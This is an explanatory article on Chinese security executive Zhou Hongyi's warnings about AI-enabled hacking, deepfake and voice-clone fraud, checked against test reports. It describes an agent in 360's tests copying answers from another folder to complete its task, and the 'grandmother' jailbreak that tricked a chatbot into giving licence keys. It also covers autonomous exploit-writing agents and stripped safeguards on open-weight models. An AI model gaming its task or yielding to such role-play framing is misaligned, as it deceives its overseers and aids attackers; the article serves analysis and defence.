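# Zhou Hongyi's warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks, deepfakes and fraud

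## Who is Zhou Hongyi, and how have his warnings changed since 2023?

Zhou Hongyi, born in Hubei province in 1970, is a Chinese internet entrepreneur who co-founded and chairs the security company 360 Security Technology (360, also known as Qihoo 360). Since early 2023 he has warned that artificial intelligence makes hacking, phishing and fraud cheaper and easier. His first company, 3721, let people reach websites by typing Chinese keywords instead of addresses in Roman letters. Yahoo bought it for $120 million and put him in charge of its China business, which he left before starting 360 with Qi Xiangdong in 2005. He sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body whose members submit policy proposals each March. He has a commercial interest in his warnings because 360 sells the kind of defences that he urges companies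 and government offices to adopt.

360, the company Zhou chairs, built its business on antivirus software, then added a web browser, an app store and a search engine. It trades on the Shanghai stock exchange. It also builds the kind of technology Zhou warns about, and released a chatbot, 360 Zhinao, in June 2023. *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0* (Lv, 2023) quotes him as saying that Chinese models had already matched GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT.

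360 owes much of its standing in China to its work for the state. Deng reports in *Chinese cybersecurity firm links US sanctions to its role in uncovering hackers* that Zhou told the firm's security conference in 2024 that it had helped Beijing uncover 54 foreign state-level hacking groups, including operatives of the CIA and the National Security Agency. By October 2026, he put the number at about 60, in a podcast interview that the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost printed as *周鸿祎谈AI* ("Zhou Hongyi on AI"). The US government put 360 on an export blacklist in 2020 and on a list of Chinese military companies in 2022. Zhou says that his firm's exposure of American hacking was a key reason for the sanctions. Washington cited national security for the blacklisting, a broad reason that is consistent with his explanation but also with several others.

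Zhou's warnings may still be right, and people who sell security products often know a lot about the threats. But many of the figures he cites, on the size of the threat and on how well 360's products meet it, come from a company with a stake in both, and 360's test results have been disputed before. In 2015 three independent antivirus laboratories accused 360 of sending them a version that ran on another firm's detection engine, while its ordinary users got a version that ran on 360's own.

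Zhou's CPPCC seat is an advisory role. The National People's Congress, which meets at the same time, is the body that legislates, and Chinese media call the two meetings the "two sessions". The national press asks CPPCC members for their views each year during the meetings, and several of Zhou's statements on AI come from interviews on the sidelines.

### The terms he uses

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not permit. In the TMTPost interview, Zhou compares it to a back door that someone forgot to lock, which even a skilled hacker must find before he can get in. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. Finding the flaw has traditionally been the slow part, done by a small number of experts, so Zhou's 2026 warnings focus on machines that can search for flaws by themselves.

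Fraud often doesn't depend on a software flaw. Phishing uses false messages or websites to trick people into giving up passwords, data or money. A deepfake is video, images or sound that AI has made or altered to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Voice cloning, a related technique, uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from a recording. All of these exploit the victim's trust in a familiar name, face or voice, a weakness that software updates can't fix.

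An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, equipped to run programs, send messages, change files or operate other software. Zhou calls the model the brain and the agent the hands and feet. He argues that a chatbot's mistake produces a false sentence, while an agent's may press a button on a production line. He uses "hacker agent" to mean an agent that carries out the steps of a cyberattack by itself and that its owner can copy at will.

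Zhou also predicts that AI will escape human control, which is a different claim from misuse by criminals and states and needs different evidence.

### 2023 and 2024: faulty models, then criminals

*ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* (Shi, 2023) reported Zhou's best-known early remark, a prediction on 23 February 2023 that ChatGPT would probably become self-aware and threaten the human race within two or three years, a period that ended in February 2026. His more modest claim in the same report, that ChatGPT was a powerful tool for cybercrime, has held up better. He pointed out that many hackers had already shown how to write phishing e-mails and attacks with it. Zhou was therefore warning about misuse from the start, and he said at the time that his company, 360, was working on ways to detect AI-generated attacks automatically.

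The warning was not original, and Zhou did not present it as original. Six weeks earlier, the American security writer Bruce Schneier had discussed a report by the security firm Check Point on malicious code that people had produced with ChatGPT, including a script that could encrypt the files on a computer. In *ChatGPT-Written Malware*, Schneier (2023) said the code "isn't that good", but thought it mattered because ChatGPT gave unskilled hackers new abilities. Zhou would make a similar argument at much greater length three years later.

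For most of 2023, Zhou focused on matters other than AI-enabled attacks and fraud. Jiemian's *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech* summarised his submission to that year's two sessions, which proposed that China catch up through open-source projects for large models and closer work between technology companies and scientific institutions. When he turned to security at 360's annual conference in August, he spoke chiefly about flaws in the models themselves. Ma (2023), in *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕,业内大咖谈AI时代“数字安全格局*, recorded his favourite example, the "grandmother loophole". In this example, ChatGPT refuses a direct request for free Windows licence keys, but writes out ten working ones if a user says their grandmother used to recite such keys to send them to sleep and asks it to describe the scene. His other example was that models invent answers when they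 have none, which is harmless when they assist a novelist but could be disastrous when they read medical scans.

The grandmother story involves both a faulty model and a potential criminal user. Zhou pointed out that the same trick could get a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, so the defect matters largely because somebody may want to exploit it. His remedy was a second, much smaller model, containing no information about bombs or crime, which would only sort the large model's incoming requests and outgoing answers. He also said that 360 was training a specialised model to tell real attacks from false alarms, and that it was right 96 to 97 per cent of the time, while human analysts did well to pass 80. The report does not explain how 360 measured either figure.

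In March 2024 criminals became more prominent in Zhou's warnings. Cui (2024) interviewed him at the two sessions for *Adviser urges focus on AI security*, shortly after OpenAI had unveiled Sora, which makes realistic video from a written description. Much of the conversation was about the American lead and how soon China could close it, but Zhou also named deepfakes as a tool for fraud and for attacks on a country's political system. In his proposal that year, he asked for security standards and evaluations to keep large models from being misused. The deepfake warning is only one sentence long, which is fairly typical of Zhou. His statements on deepfakes and fraud are few and short, while he has discussed hacking at length and in detail.

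By the summer, Zhou was giving as much weight to the misuse of AI as to the models' own defects. In an interview with China Daily on 31 July, he described two major challenges: the security risks inherent in large language models, and malicious actors' use of AI to develop attack software and phishing websites (Ma, 2024). He said that traditional security methods could not cope with either, and that only AI could counter AI. He has held that view ever since, although the threat he applies it to has changed several times.

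### 2025 and 2026: agents and automatic hacking

In early 2025, as Chinese companies and government offices were adopting DeepSeek, a capable Chinese model, Zhou's focus moved away from criminals again. Interviewed on 9 March for the Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025), he talked mainly about what could go wrong inside organisations that installed such systems. An employee could add confidential papers to the company's knowledge base, the store of internal documents that the model draws on, and the model could later reveal them to somebody with no right to see them. An agent with access to the firm's computers could be attacked and then send harmful e-mails or halt a production line. Attackers in these scenarios target AI and no longer use it as a weapon. Zhou had also softened his view of invented answers since 2023, and now called them an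 inherent trait of AI that also helps it to imagine new drug molecules.

In the summer of 2025 Zhou returned to AI as a weapon, in the form of hacker agents. On 24 July he told a World Internet Conference forum that future hackers might control dozens of AI agents, turning a contest between humans into one of humans against machines, according to *How AI and Big Data Are Redefining Global Cybersecurity*, a summary from 360's own technical channel, 360 Tech Engineering. *AI roadmap key to staving off challenges* (Ma, 2025) reports that on 6 August he told 360's annual conference that "we now confront 'agent hackers'", individuals who command hundreds of agents. Within two weeks he had gone from predicting hackers with dozens of agents to describing existing ones with hundreds. Neither account mentions an incident that would explain the difference. Translation and summary may explain some of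 it, but it is a reason to treat the numbers in his speeches as illustrations of scale. At the August conference he also introduced 360's own security agents, which he described as a way of cloning the judgement of its best analysts.

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits, and restricted access to it. This gave Zhou a much more concrete example, and he built his speech of 24 June around it. He argued that for thirty years the balance between attackers and defenders had depended on vulnerabilities being hard to find, and that AI was now ending that. In the same speech he launched Tulongfeng, 360's own system for finding vulnerabilities, as a Chinese Mythos. The fullest version of the argument, Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业，“旧药方”失灵，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos应对新风险* (2026), has a disclaimer marking it as company publicity.

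In *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*, a report on the same day's events, Wang quotes Zhou telling his audience that firms like his will probably be finished off by a newcomer to the industry, not by a competitor they already know. He meant Mythos, and the publicity text puts this worry less bluntly. If a machine can find flaws quickly and cheaply, security companies can no longer charge as much for scarce human expertise. Zhou was therefore describing a danger to both China's networks and his own business, and it is hard to say from the speech alone which concerned him more.

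He made the argument at a cybersecurity forum in Tianjin on 2 September. Sina's *周鸿祎：AI已改变网络攻防格局，需打造自动化攻防新体系* (2026) reports that he listed the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities among the main security risks from AI. Yicai's *周鸿祎呼吁网安行业尽快形成AI漏洞发现、自动化防御和智能体安全体系* (2026) reports that, under the slogan "using models to govern models", he proposed defending with AI and giving people the means to audit an agent, intervene in what it does and block it.

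Zhou's warnings have followed the industry's news rather closely: ChatGPT in 2023, Sora in March 2024, DeepSeek in March 2025 and Mythos in 2026. Salesmanship and changes in the technology could both explain this. A security company benefits from talking about whatever its customers have just read about, but the technology did change in these years, and someone still talking about licence keys and grandmothers in 2026 would have missed the more serious problem.

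### What he says now about attacks by people

In the TMTPost interview of October 2026, Zhou compares misuse with his other fears about AI and ranks it surprisingly low. He says that misuse by bad people is not the AI's fault and can be isolated. A model may also make random errors. He thinks the most likely failure, which he considers unavoidable, is that an agent pursues the goal people gave it by means they never intended. In 360's own tests, for example, an agent found the answers in another folder on the disk and copied them. Zhou has also dropped the reasoning behind his February 2023 prediction. He now says that AI doesn't need consciousness to harm people, because a strong enough goal is sufficient.

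Zhou's confidence that misuse can be isolated is hard to reconcile with what he says a few minutes earlier. A human hacker who scores 100 out of 100 is rare, he argues, but someone with a hacker agent that scores 80 can make a thousand copies of it, none of which needs sleep, and he predicts that humans will be unable to withstand such automated attacks. He may mean that defenders with their own AI could contain these attacks, which would fit his slogan, but he doesn't say so.

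Zhou's views on open-source models, which anyone can download and run, show a similar tension. In June, by Wang's account, he warned that people who cannot program might soon produce attack code with AI. In October he attributed much the same warning to Americans who dislike open source, saying they compare it to nuclear proliferation because any petty criminal could launch an attack. He expects open source to win and regards it as China's great advantage. He also suspects that American labs exaggerate somewhat when they report that their models have escaped control or hacked something, partly to prove how advanced they are and partly to encourage rules that would hold back rivals trying to catch up. He still thinks the underlying danger is real and that much of what sounds far-fetched today could happen in two or three years.

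## How does he say AI makes hacking easier, and does the evidence agree?

Zhou made his fullest case on 24 June 2026, in a speech to 360's annual conference whose text appears in 新浪网's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026). He began with two schools of hacking. The older one tried to break codes and passwords, and good encryption could keep it out. The newer one looked for vulnerabilities, which let an attacker into a system without breaking any code. Once that worked, he said, cybersecurity became a contest to find vulnerabilities first, and it has been one for thirty years.

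Attackers and defenders stayed roughly even because vulnerabilities were so hard to find. Zhou said people at 360 compare finding one to winning the lottery. A good zero-day, a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about, could therefore sell for a million dollars or even ten million on the black market. Defenders' systems had plenty of holes, but attackers found them too slowly to exploit them fully.

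Zhou argued that Mythos ends this scarcity in four ways. It finds flaws 100 times faster. It will also find far more of them, since a machine can search old code around the clock while an expert studies one target at a time. It brings the computing cost of a valuable vulnerability below $1,000. And it lets untrained people do what trained hackers can, a change that Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*, translated as having "democratised" cyberattacks. Later in the speech, he summarised these changes in round numbers as 100 times the speed, 100 times as many vulnerabilities, a hundredth of the difficulty and a thousandth of the cost.

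Two days earlier, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Unlike Zhou, they had no commercial interest in selling Chinese security products. His general claim that AI makes hacking easier is therefore fairly uncontroversial, and the doubts concern his figures and his account of who benefits.

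### His figures and Anthropic's

Anthropic's researchers described their tests of Mythos on the day the company announced it (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read, run and test the code. They ran many copies in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth attention.

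Zhou's two main examples come from these tests, and he gives the flaws' ages correctly. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which handles video for a large part of the internet. Zhou also said Mythos took less than 24 hours to find the OpenBSD flaw, but Carlini and colleagues give the cost of that search and not how long it took.

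Neither flaw is as useful to an attacker as his audience probably assumed, because he had just described a vulnerability as something that lets a stranger control your computer when you open a document. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, which could bring down a company's network, but it does not give the attacker control. The researchers did not rate the FFmpeg flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Zhou could have used a better example from FreeBSD, another operating system, where Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of a server.

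His cost figure, which he attributed only to "relevant estimates", depends on what one counts. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Spread over just two dozen findings, $20,000 comes to about $830 each, so Zhou's "under $1,000" is reasonable as an average for all of them. However, he applied it to high-value vulnerabilities, and the most serious finding from this search was the crash. Somebody who wanted only that flaw would have paid for the whole search. The FFmpeg search cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs and produced several important flaws.

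These sums exclude the cost of the human experts who check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to a program's maintainers. They also exclude much of the cost of writing an exploit, which in one complicated Linux case took under a day and cost under $2,000. Zhou did not explain his claim that costs had fallen a thousandfold. Dividing a black-market price of $1 million by $1,000 would give that figure, but the black-market price includes the seller's profit, while the $1,000 covers only computing.

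The hundredfold gain in speed is harder to check. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos took hours to write exploits that professional testers told them would have taken weeks, which could mean anything from tens of times faster to more than a hundred times faster. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access, reported that the newest models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, which is at least 17 times faster. Zhou also said that Mythos had verified 18 vulnerabilities in six hours and built eight complete attack weapons in 12 hours, but he gave no source for either figure.

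The hundredfold rise in vulnerabilities that Zhou described had not happened when he spoke. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded each month by 21 organisations. The count was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and about 3.6 times in May. It will probably rise further, because organisations often record a flaw well after somebody has found it.

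Epoch AI also distinguishes between finding flaws and writing exploits, which Zhou tends to treat as one ability. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The test set-up lacked some of the browser's usual protections. The size of the advance in finding flaws is less clear. The surge in recorded vulnerabilities may partly reflect spending, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AI had apparently been eroding the scarcity Zhou describes for some time before April, and the bigger change that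 month was in turning flaws into attacks.

The evidence mostly supports Zhou on human help. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos had found nearly all of these vulnerabilities "without any human steering", though people still chose the software, built the testing system and, for some browser attacks, worked with the model to make an exploit more severe. Zhou said that Anthropic meant to teach the model to find flaws so that programmers could trust AI-written code. Carlini and colleagues say they did not train it specifically for this, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, any company that builds a good enough programming model may find that it can also hack, which strengthens Zhou's warning.

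Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has reasons to make Mythos sound impressive. In April more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed, so the researchers could not publish the details, and outsiders could check only a few of the flaws.

### Hacker agents and the advantage of copying

By September Zhou had arranged his argument into what he called three layers: AI can find vulnerabilities automatically, and already does so better than humans; it can use them to attack networks automatically; and it will break through the rules and permissions people set for it. According to 紫牛新闻's *全球公共安全合作论坛上周鸿祎发声* (2026), a report of his speech at a public security forum in Lianyungang, he repeated the claims of a hundredfold speed and a thousandth of the cost. "Better than humans" goes a little beyond the evidence. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos as good as elite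 researchers and said it had not discovered any new kinds of flaw.

The hacker agent belongs to the second layer. In a March interview, *《环球时报》采访全国政协委员、360集团创始人周鸿祎*, Zhou said that people make one by building a hacker's experience and skills into an agent, and that copying it then takes only computing power. In June he added that an AI hacker with only 60 to 70 per cent of a human expert's skill would still win, because its owner could produce millions of them instantly.

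He didn't say how he would measure skill. Suppose it means the share of targets an attacker gets into. In an invented example, a human expert attacks 10 targets and gets into 1, a success rate of 10 per cent. An agent with 65 per cent of the expert's skill would have a success rate of 6.5 per cent, so a thousand copies, each attacking 10 different targets, would get into 650 of the 10,000. Even if the agent's success rate were 1 per cent, a tenth of the expert's, the copies would get into 100.

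The copies need computing power, and recent tests suggest what it would cost. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares the cost of long attempts to take over a simulated company network. One attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did not get as far. At those prices, 10,000 attempts would cost about $850,000, $460,000 and $12,000. A government could easily afford any of these, but a petty criminal could afford only the last, unless he used somebody else's account, as several of the attackers described below did.

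The example also depends on there being 10,000 targets with unrepaired flaws. A gang that will rob anybody can look for the weakest targets, but a spy who wants one ministry's files cannot. If the software's owners repair the flaw the agents rely on, the success rate falls for every copy of the agent at once.

Copying helps much less against a single target if the copies share the same blind spots. A thousand copies with independent chances of 6.5 per cent each would almost certainly get in at least once, but extra copies don't help if they all fail for the same reason. AISI's tests include something like both cases. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, so repetition helped. AISI thinks the 32-step job would take a person about 20 hours. On another network, built to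 resemble industrial control systems, the same version never finished despite repeated attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed that one in 3 of 10 attempts a month later.

These networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Zhou's arithmetic also leaves out detection, since a thousand clumsy intruders would give defenders more chances to notice an attack.

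### Who has gained these powers?

Attacks largely run by AI had already happened when Zhou gave his speech. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's Claude model to spy on organisations in several countries. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, against about 30 targets, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, notes that the attackers broke into only a small number of them. Claude's role was close to what Zhou means by a hacker agent. But Anthropic attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so it provides little evidence about what ordinary people can do.

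Later cases come closer to his claim. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that Anthropic, its publisher, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least four websites through a previously unknown flaw, and took about 140,000 records from a campaigning platform. In another, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran a continuous automated search for vulnerabilities, and one part of it found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says these operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

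None of these people were complete beginners. The activist had built a scanning tool, and one of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. They seem to be people with some skill doing what used to take a large, expert team. In a study of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out more for how well they organise AI systems than for their technical skill. Organising AI systems also takes skill, but that skill is much more common than the ability to find a zero-day.

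The cases also suggest that Zhou pays too much attention to vulnerabilities. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen credentials, which work even when the software has no flaws. Anthropic argues that commentators focus too much on the mass production of exploits, and that the greater risk is that AI speeds up every stage of an attack, from choosing a way in to sorting the stolen data. People still picked the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken. None of the hackers used Mythos; they did the damage with weaker models that were already on general sale. The cases show what is possible but not how common it is, because Anthropic chose them for being unusual and can see only what people do with its own models.

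Restricting access to Mythos does not keep similar abilities out of reach for long. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in an analysis listed under its *Open-weight models*, that the best downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Users can run a downloaded model where nobody monitors them, and can often remove its safeguards. They hardly need to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards, which already allow it to help develop exploits, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also reports an evaluation in which the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it received.

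Six to seven months after the April announcement of Mythos would be October or November 2026, but downloadable models may not match Mythos by then. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether they would match such an unusually large jump, and CAISI still placed GLM-5.2 well behind the strongest closed American models.

Even so, one of Zhou's more dramatic predictions has partly come true. In June he imagined a company publishing a repair in the morning, an AI working out the flaw from it by noon, and attackers using the flaw that night. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer downloadable model, had turned published repairs for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI's researchers ran that experiment, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do. The best evidence about beginners is still an anecdote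 from Carlini and colleagues, which Zhou retold in his speech. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. These engineers had access to Mythos and worked for the company that made it, so they may not be typical beginners.

### Could defenders come out ahead?

In his March interview, three months before the June speech, Zhou was much more hopeful about the same technology. He said security companies had always assumed that large programs must contain flaws, so they planned for what to do once a hacker was inside. He thought agents trained to find flaws could change that. If they removed half the vulnerabilities in a program and could not find the rest, he reasoned, hackers might not be able to either.

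This works only if attackers' tools miss roughly the same flaws as defenders' tools. If a program had 100 flaws and defenders repaired 50, an attacker whose AI found the same 50 would have nothing to exploit, but one whose AI found a random half of the remaining flaws would still have 25. Shared blind spots therefore help the defenders Zhou described in March, and weaken the thousand copies he described in June when those copies all attack the same well-maintained target.

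The curl result gives some support to the March argument, since earlier tools had left Mythos very little to find. So does the result for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but that after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them remotely, because of the kernel's layers of defence. In June Zhou had compared the industry's habit of piling up defences to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Some of the kernel's layers evidently still work, although the researchers expect those that merely make an attack tedious to lose much of their value against AI, which can keep repeating tedious steps.

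Repair is the weak point. When Anthropic announced Mythos, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, and even a known flaw remains until somebody installs the fix. New vulnerabilities also keep appearing. Zhou said in June that human programmers leave four to six in every thousand lines of code, and that AI writes dozens of times as much code as they do. Attackers' tools are improving too. AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A newer model may therefore find flaws in a program that an earlier one has searched thoroughly.

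Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run, as they did with earlier automated tools for finding flaws, which at first worried people for the same reason. They also expect a difficult transition, in which attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release such models carelessly. Zhou's two accounts are reasonably consistent if the June one describes the transition and the March one describes what might follow, though he has not said this himself. For organisations facing the transition, AISI recommends ordinary precautions: installing security updates regularly, controlling who has access to what, configuring systems securely and keeping thorough logs.

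## What has he said about phishing, deepfakes and voice fraud, and what do recorded cases show?

Zhou made his most direct statement on fraud in his March 2024 interview with Cui, when he said AI could make "more targeted and realistic 'deepfake' content for fraud" and even serve "as a weapon to sabotage a country's political and national security systems". 360 reposted the passage on its user forum beside extracts from two Chinese-language reports on his views that week, neither of which mentions deepfakes.

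His remarks on phishing are just as short. He spoke about ChatGPT e-mails in February 2023 and fake websites in the summer of 2024. *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models* (Ma, 2024) records no example of such a website from the later interview, and no estimate of how often criminals build them with AI.

Zhou does not appear to have commented in the Chinese or English press on voice cloning, or on scams in which a caller imitates a relative. He may have discussed them on Weibo or Douyin, two Chinese social networks that are hard to search from outside. But fraud was also not among the three AI threats that 紫牛新闻 reported him listing at the Lianyungang public security forum, though it would have been an obvious subject there.

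Qi Xiangdong, who founded 360 with Zhou and now chairs another security company, Qi-Anxin, gave a somewhat fuller warning a year after Zhou's remark on deepfakes. *AI advance prompting security safeguards* (Ouyang, 2025) reports that he said AI was intensifying phishing scams, and that attackers could use face-swapping and voice cloning to spread false information and commit fraud online. Voice cloning is his main addition to Zhou's warning. He asked for compulsory rules on large models and data security, regular security "health checks" for businesses, and a special fund to speed up the adoption of AI security products. Qi is also a CPPCC member, and he has much the same commercial interest as Zhou, since these measures would bring work to firms like his. He too gave no actual case, and soon moved on to attacks on smart cities and industrial control systems.

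A third security executive on the CPPCC, Xiao Xinguang of Antiy, was more concrete and described an actual case, which Zhou has not done in his remarks on fraud. Xiao told Guo, in *专访全国政协委员、安天科技肖新光*, that two of his colleagues who had given interviews to the same television programme received face-swap blackmail messages at the same time in 2025. He and his staff concluded that a gang was following news programmes, collecting details about the people who appeared, finding their contact information and sending them faked material with a demand.

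### The Hong Kong video meeting

Ma describes a fraud case directly after Zhou's remark about phishing websites in the article. Readers could mistake it for one of Zhou's examples, but Ma reports it without attributing it to him.

The victim was Arup, a design and engineering firm based in London. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong branch received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, the message told him to carry out a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference with what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues. Police said everyone else on the call was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The criminals had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used AI to imitate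 their voices. The employee sent HK$200 million (about US$26 million) in 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only when he checked with headquarters.

The criminals had recorded the meeting in advance, so the fake colleagues never interacted with the employee, according to China Daily (2024). The criminals used the recording to give instructions, then ended the conference and sent further orders by instant message.

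The fraud probably worked because each step removed a reason for doubt. Secrecy gave the employee a reason not to mention the payments to anyone nearby. An odd message from a senior manager might have made him suspicious, but the meeting seemed to confirm the message, and most people trust several familiar faces and voices more than an e-mail. The financial officer's rank would also have made it awkward to ask questions. When he made the first transfer, the fraudsters had supplied all his evidence that the request was genuine.

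Calling headquarters before that transfer, on a number from the company's own directory, would have stopped the fraud, but the employee made this check only after the money had gone. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) similarly advises the public to hang up, look up the organisation's number and ring it directly. It also suggests that families agree on a secret word.

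An unexpected question during the meeting would also have exposed a recording, but criminals can now swap faces during a live call. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed a lawyer in Australia for *我被AI诈骗盯上了* ("AI scammers targeted me"). A swindler had used the lawyer's photographs to court a woman online. When she asked for a video call, the man took almost an hour to prepare and then appeared with the lawyer's face. She thought the voice did not suit the face, so she searched for the photographs, found the lawyer and did not make the $50,000 investment the man was urging. Another interviewee asked a suspicious caller to turn her head to the side, because face-swapping software often fails at that angle, and the caller refused. Developers may fix the faults that such tests rely on, but calling back on a known number works however good the fake is.

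Hong Kong had few other cases like it that year. The government counted three deepfake fraud cases from January to November 2024. In May, another multinational lost HK$4 million after a sham meeting with a fake financial officer.

### Imitated voices

*杀猪盘用上了AI，骗局开始批量生产* ("Romance and investment scams have adopted AI"; Gao, 2026) recounts a voice-cloning case that China's Supreme People's Court described at a press conference in February 2026. An accomplice in China went to the homes of old people who lived alone and dialled a number, and the organiser, who was abroad, spoke to them in an AI imitation of their grandson's voice. Three people lost a total of 60,000 yuan.

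AI supplied only the voice. The gang still had to find old people who lived alone, learn about their grandsons and send an accomplice to the door. This took time, and the visit exposed the accomplice to arrest, so a beginner could not easily repeat the fraud a thousand times.

Another of Li and colleagues' interviewees, a businessman in Quanzhou, described a simpler attempt from 2025. He had left a voice channel open after playing an online game with a friend. Someone joined under a copy of the friend's username, said a few words in what sounded exactly like the friend's voice, and then asked in writing for 5,000 yuan. The businessman noticed that the software listed his real friend as offline, and he did not pay. He guesses that the stranger had listened to their conversation and cloned the voice from it. He also said he might have sent a few hundred yuan, or even one or two thousand, without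 thinking. People who lose such small sums may never report the loss or learn that the voice was fake.

### How much fraud uses AI?

In 2023, fear of AI fraud was out of proportion to the number of recorded cases. That spring, police in Baotou announced that a swindler had used a fake face and voice to take 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes from the head of a company in Fuzhou. Reports of a nationwide outbreak followed, but in June police told reporters that these were untrue and that the whole country had seen fewer than ten such cases, according to Nanhai Today's *视频确认了 钱还是被骗了* (2023). A police expert said such cases were rare because the fraud was expensive to carry out. The criminal needed many pictures and voice samples of the person he was imitating, control of that person's WeChat account, and a good knowledge of that person's relationship with the victim.

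By September 2026 Chinese police had solved more than 300 face-swap fraud cases involving over 500 million yuan, the largest worth 20 million yuan. These figures are third-hand: Gao takes them from the *Economic Observer*, a Chinese newspaper, which cited a notice from the Ministry of Public Security. In July, the head of the ministry's criminal investigation bureau listed criminals who pose as acquaintances or authority figures among the main AI threats. He also reported more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours in six months, but Science and Technology Daily's *公安部：多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪* (2026) includes no count of AI fraud from him.

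If the 300 figure is right, cases have risen at least thirtyfold since Zhou's first warnings, although the 2023 number covers known cases and the 2026 number only solved ones. The rise fits what he said in March 2024, but it started from almost nothing, and growth rates quoted by security companies can look large for the same reason. In *《2024人工智能安全报告》:2023年AI深度伪造欺诈增长30倍*, 奇欣 reports that Qi-Anxin said deepfake fraud grew by 3,000 per cent in 2023, but a rise from one case to 31 would produce the same percentage.

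Face-swapping remains a tiny part of the fraud that Chinese police deal with. They solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025 (Yicai Global, 2026), and the 300 face-swapping cases equal about 0.12 per cent of that. The comparison is rough because nobody has said when the count of 300 began. *Crackdown on telecom fraud yields results* (Wang, 2025) reports that police solved 1.74 million cases between 2021 and July 2025. If the count of 300 goes back several years, that total might be a better denominator, and the share would be under 0.02 per cent. If all 300 cases fell in the first eight months of 2026, and police solved fraud cases at the 2025 rate, the share would be about 0.17 per cent.

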